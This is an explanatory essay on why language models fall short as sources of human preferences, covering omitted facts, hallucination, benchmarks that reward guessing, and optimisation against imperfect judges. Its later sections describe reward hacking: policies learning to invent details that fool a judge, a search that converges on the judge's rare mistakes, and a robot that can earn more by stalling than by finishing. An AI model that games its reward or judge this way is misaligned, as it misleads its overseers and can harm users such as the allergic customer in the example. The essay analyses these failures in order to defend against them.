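A learner that overestimates how often people engage with videos they enjoy will treat a lack of engagement as stronger evidence of disinterest than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a user enjoys cooking videos, and people press "like" on 8% of the videos they enjoy and none of the others. After she has watched ten cooking videos without pressing "like", there is still a 30% chance that she enjoys them. A learner that assumes people press "like" on half the videos they enjoy would put the chance at 0.1% and stop showing her cooking videos.

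Records of what people did can fill the gap. When Chen and colleagues withheld the user's own history from Qwen3-235B, the chance that it ranked an action she took above one she didn't take fell from 67% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Her age, her profile and the video barely helped the model predict what she would do.

Population data also help. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) simulated daily routines, another subject that few people describe. Giving the model survey data on how people spend their time raised the correlation between simulated and real routines from 0.53 to 0.91. The real routines also came from time-use data, so the result shows that a model can use such data, but not that it can simulate routines well without them.

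### Images have captions, and captions leave things out

Pictures can teach a model some facts that writers omit. A yellow banana looks yellow whether or not the caption mentions it. Pictures help less with what is absent, because nobody captions a picture of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots". In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of information that captions usually lack. The table shows how often each occurs in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, and how accurately models answered questions that required it. OpenCLIP is a family of models trained only on LAION.

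| Kind of information | Share of captions | One of the two largest OpenCLIP models | Best commercial model tested | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, such as "left of" | 0.1% | 26% | 98.5% | 25% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 60% | 92% | 11% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 59% | 97% | 50% |
| What is absent | 0.1% | 13% | 65% | 25% |

Larger OpenCLIP models and more captions helped with counting but hardly at all with the rest. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that speakers of every language leave out the same things. The newest commercial models tested, from 2024, had closed most of the gap on position and time. Their developers don't publish their training data, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from scale and how much from deliberately collecting the missing information. All of them still had trouble recognising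 absence, which a household robot often has to do, for example when checking that a cup has no drink in it before putting it away.

People often supply information they would normally leave out when they are asked for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent, compared with 52% when the instructions requested it. Requiring longer captions didn't have this effect, because people wrote more about what they would have mentioned anyway. A designer who surveys shoppers could likewise ask how often they buy a bar without turning it over.

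### Facts that text mentions once

Some facts are hard to learn because they rarely appear in text and follow no pattern. The standard example is a person's birthday, which a model can't infer from the person's name and can learn only if the training text states it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a well-trained base model will state falsehoods about such facts even if its training text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of plausible statements that are true and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible statements that are false. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The test is a mixture, half of it drawn from the true training text and half from random falsehoods. If the classifier is wrong about a fraction $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$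 of the mixture, the fraction of falsehoods in the model's own output is at least

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. The idea is that a model which produced only true statements would have to give them higher probabilities than false ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the middle term is only 0.3%. If the classifier gets 10% of the mixture wrong, nearly 20% of the birthdays the model states will be wrong.

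The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate of how much is missing from the sample. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each invented a title for his dissertation. A few questions about one man don't measure how common such errors are. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), notes that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

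Preference learning needs many facts that resemble birthdays, such as what a particular café puts in its fish sauce, or which vegetable one customer's daughter refuses to eat. A larger model can remember more of what people wrote down, but nobody may have written these facts down. Search can find the café's recipe if the café has published it, but not the daughter's tastes. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, search made some models' estimates of unpublished statistics worse.

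### Facts that change

A model's training text also ends at some date, so it doesn't cover later changes. Even when text includes the latest news, Gordon and Van Durme noticed, years of sentences calling George Bush the president can outnumber the recent ones about Barack Obama. A learner therefore has to consider the dates of sentences as well as their number.

Suppose 2% of snack recipes change each month, and each change makes the model's answer false. A model that was right about every recipe when its training text ended would be wrong about roughly 22% of them a year later. Its confidence would be the same, because the model has not changed. Any correction to its intervals that a designer calculated at the start would also be out of date. The model's answer could endanger someone with a nut allergy if a bar that used to contain no nuts now contains them.

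A language model's knowledge of general relationships stays accurate longer than its knowledge of particular facts. The prior that Zou and Liu elicited from Gemini still improved predictions of home sales that occurred after Gemini was trained, presumably because larger homes still cost more. For particular facts, the designer can connect the learner to a current source, such as the shop's database or the label, and use the language model to interpret the information retrieved.

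### Why a model guesses

Missing facts would do less harm if the model answered "I don't know" when it lacked them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers train and select models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose that for 80% of the bars in a shop, two models each know whether the bar contains nuts. For the other 20%, the first model abstains, while the second guesses and is right 70% of the time.

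| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when it doesn't know | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80 |
| Always answers | 94% | 6% | 0% | 94 |

The benchmark ranks the second model higher, but a shopper with an allergy would be much safer with the first. A preference learner that used the second model would receive guesses and known facts in the same form and could not distinguish them.

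Deducting points for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess when unsure. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points, guessing with probability $p$ of being right raises the expected score only when $p>c/(1+c)$. With $c=3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

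Asking a model for its confidence is only a partial substitute. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six open models for the percentage chance that each possible answer to an exam question was right. The average gap between these percentages and the truth was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained ones in their usual chat format. This test was harder than asking only about a model's preferred answer, but a preference learner also needs probabilities for possibilities that the model rates as unlikely.

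Guessing seems easier to fix than the other gaps. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no model can answer every question, because some have no available answer, but a model can always abstain. When it does, a designer can look the fact up or ask someone.

### A judge that is right about 99% of dinners

Whether a judge with a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how a system uses the judgements.

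Suppose a meal service cooks for a customer with a nut allergy. It generates possible dinners, a language model scores each one from 0 to 10 by how good it would be for her, and the service always serves the dinner with the highest score. The scores are exactly right for 99% of dinners, whose values are spread evenly over that range. The other 1% come with a rare sauce that contains ground nuts. The model's training text describes the sauce as delicious but doesn't list its ingredients, so the model gives these dinners a 10, when their actual value to her is −50.

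| Dinners compared | Chance that the chosen one contains nuts | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.0 | −28 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 | −50 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. A short search helps because it finds better ordinary dinners, but a longer one almost always ends at one of the judge's mistakes. The problem can't be seen in the scores, which keep rising while the real value falls. A more accurate judge only delays it. If 1% of dinners contain nuts, the chance of serving nuts reaches one half when the service compares 69 dinners. If one dinner in 10,000 contains them, the chance reaches one half at about 6,900 dinners, and training a policy can involve millions of attempts.

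Optimisation does the most damage when errors are rare, large overestimates. The service chooses the nut sauce because the model's mistake gives it the top score. If the model scored nut dinners just like the others, the chosen dinner would contain nuts 1% of the time, however many dinners the service compared. Small errors spread over all dinners are also fairly harmless. If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors have a tenth of the true values' variance, the chosen dinner's true value is on average 91% as far above the mean as its score.

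### When a policy trains against the judgement

Training a policy works like a long search, except that the policy changes gradually towards whatever scores well. Training can also cause the judge to make new mistakes. The earlier judge has learned the relevant fact in 60% of comparisons, otherwise picks the more detailed answer, and is right 72% of the time overall. Inventing details doesn't raise the policy's score where the judge has learned the fact, but it does elsewhere. If the policy learns to add false details in all of those other cases, the judge's accuracy on its answers falls to 60%. The false details end up concentrated in answers that depend on the rare and recent facts the judge hasn't learned.

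The reaching robot that Tien and colleagues trained failed in a similar way, though without a language model. Its reward function was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, but these included few of the strange movements that later emerged in training, so the accuracy figure couldn't be used to predict how the function would score those movements.

Rewards from pretrained models are often less accurate than that. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulated robot according to how closely its camera image matches a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", as measured by CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. The score rose as it should in 72% of comparisons between images from successive stages of successful attempts. Combining this reward with a handwritten one still led to faster learning and higher success rates than the handwritten reward alone,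 so a rough reward can evidently help when another reward defines the task.

The form of the reward matters as well as its accuracy. One part of the formula in *Reward-Zero* is a bonus that the robot receives at every step when the match $\Phi$ is high:

$$\beta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\Phi-\tau)}}\,(1+\Delta\Phi),$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is any improvement since the last step. With the default settings ($\beta=0.5$, $k=10$, $\tau=0.7$), a robot that holds the drawer nearly open at $\Phi=0.9$ earns about 0.44 per step. If an episode ended as soon as the drawer was fully open, waiting for 80 steps would earn 35 points that finishing would forfeit. The handwritten reward for finishing would have to be larger than this to make finishing worthwhile. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because its extra rewards cancel over a whole run, whereas this bonus accumulates.

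### Keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour

The most common defence is the penalty described earlier, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour during training on feedback. The table applies the same formula to the dinners, where $R(y)$ is the judge's score and $p_0(y)$ represents the untrained service's choices.

| Strength of the penalty, $\tau$ | Chance of nuts | Average real value |
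|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 50% | −20 |

A moderate penalty keeps some of the benefit of optimisation and avoids most of the harm. But the judge's average score rises all the way down the table, so the designer has to check what the dinners contain to find the right strength. The penalty also discourages all unfamiliar dinners alike, including any the customer would love. It works best against behaviour that almost never occurs before training, such as a robot arm spinning in place. It works less well here because the model already suggested dinners with the dangerous sauce before training.

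### Separating the search from the facts

Another defence is to ask the language model for the facts in advance, so that the optimiser never interacts with it. This limits the danger, raised in a reply under Armstrong's post, that the optimiser might learn to fool the model. The meal service could have the model list the allergens in each of its 500 ingredients, store the answers, and let the search read only that list. The description of a dinner could then not affect which allergens are recorded for its ingredients.

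The search can still exploit any mistake in the list. If the sauce is wrongly listed as nut-free, the service will serve it as before. No one could check a million dinners, but a person can check the 500 entries once, starting with the ingredients that could do the most harm.

### Staying unsure, and asking

A learner can also keep several possible values for each outcome instead of a single score. If the model gave the sauce a 10% chance of containing nuts, a dinner with it would be worth $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$ on average. Even a 1% chance would lower the average to 9.4, which is less than the best of 100 ordinary dinners, worth about 9.9. So a small amount of doubt is enough to protect her when there are good alternatives.

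However, the model has to be uncertain in the first place, and training that rewards guesses tends to remove that uncertainty. Consulting several models adds little if they share the same mistake, as Zou and Liu found they often do. Too much doubt is also a problem, because a service that assumed the worst about every ingredient it couldn't verify would keep serving the same few dinners.

Because a model can be confidently wrong, the service also needs to follow the earlier rule for allergies and ask regardless of the model's estimate. For this customer, that means confirming the ingredients of any dinner it hasn't served her before. It also has to ask someone who knows the ingredients, such as the cook who makes the sauce, because the customer may never have heard of it.

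A person's check can fail under repeated search, as the judge did. Suppose the cook misses the nuts 5% of the time. Among 1,000 dinners, about ten contain the sauce, and these have the highest scores. If the service responds to each rejection by proposing the next dinner on its list, the chance that one of the ten gets past the cook is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If it removes every dinner with the sauce after the first rejection, the chance stays at 5%.
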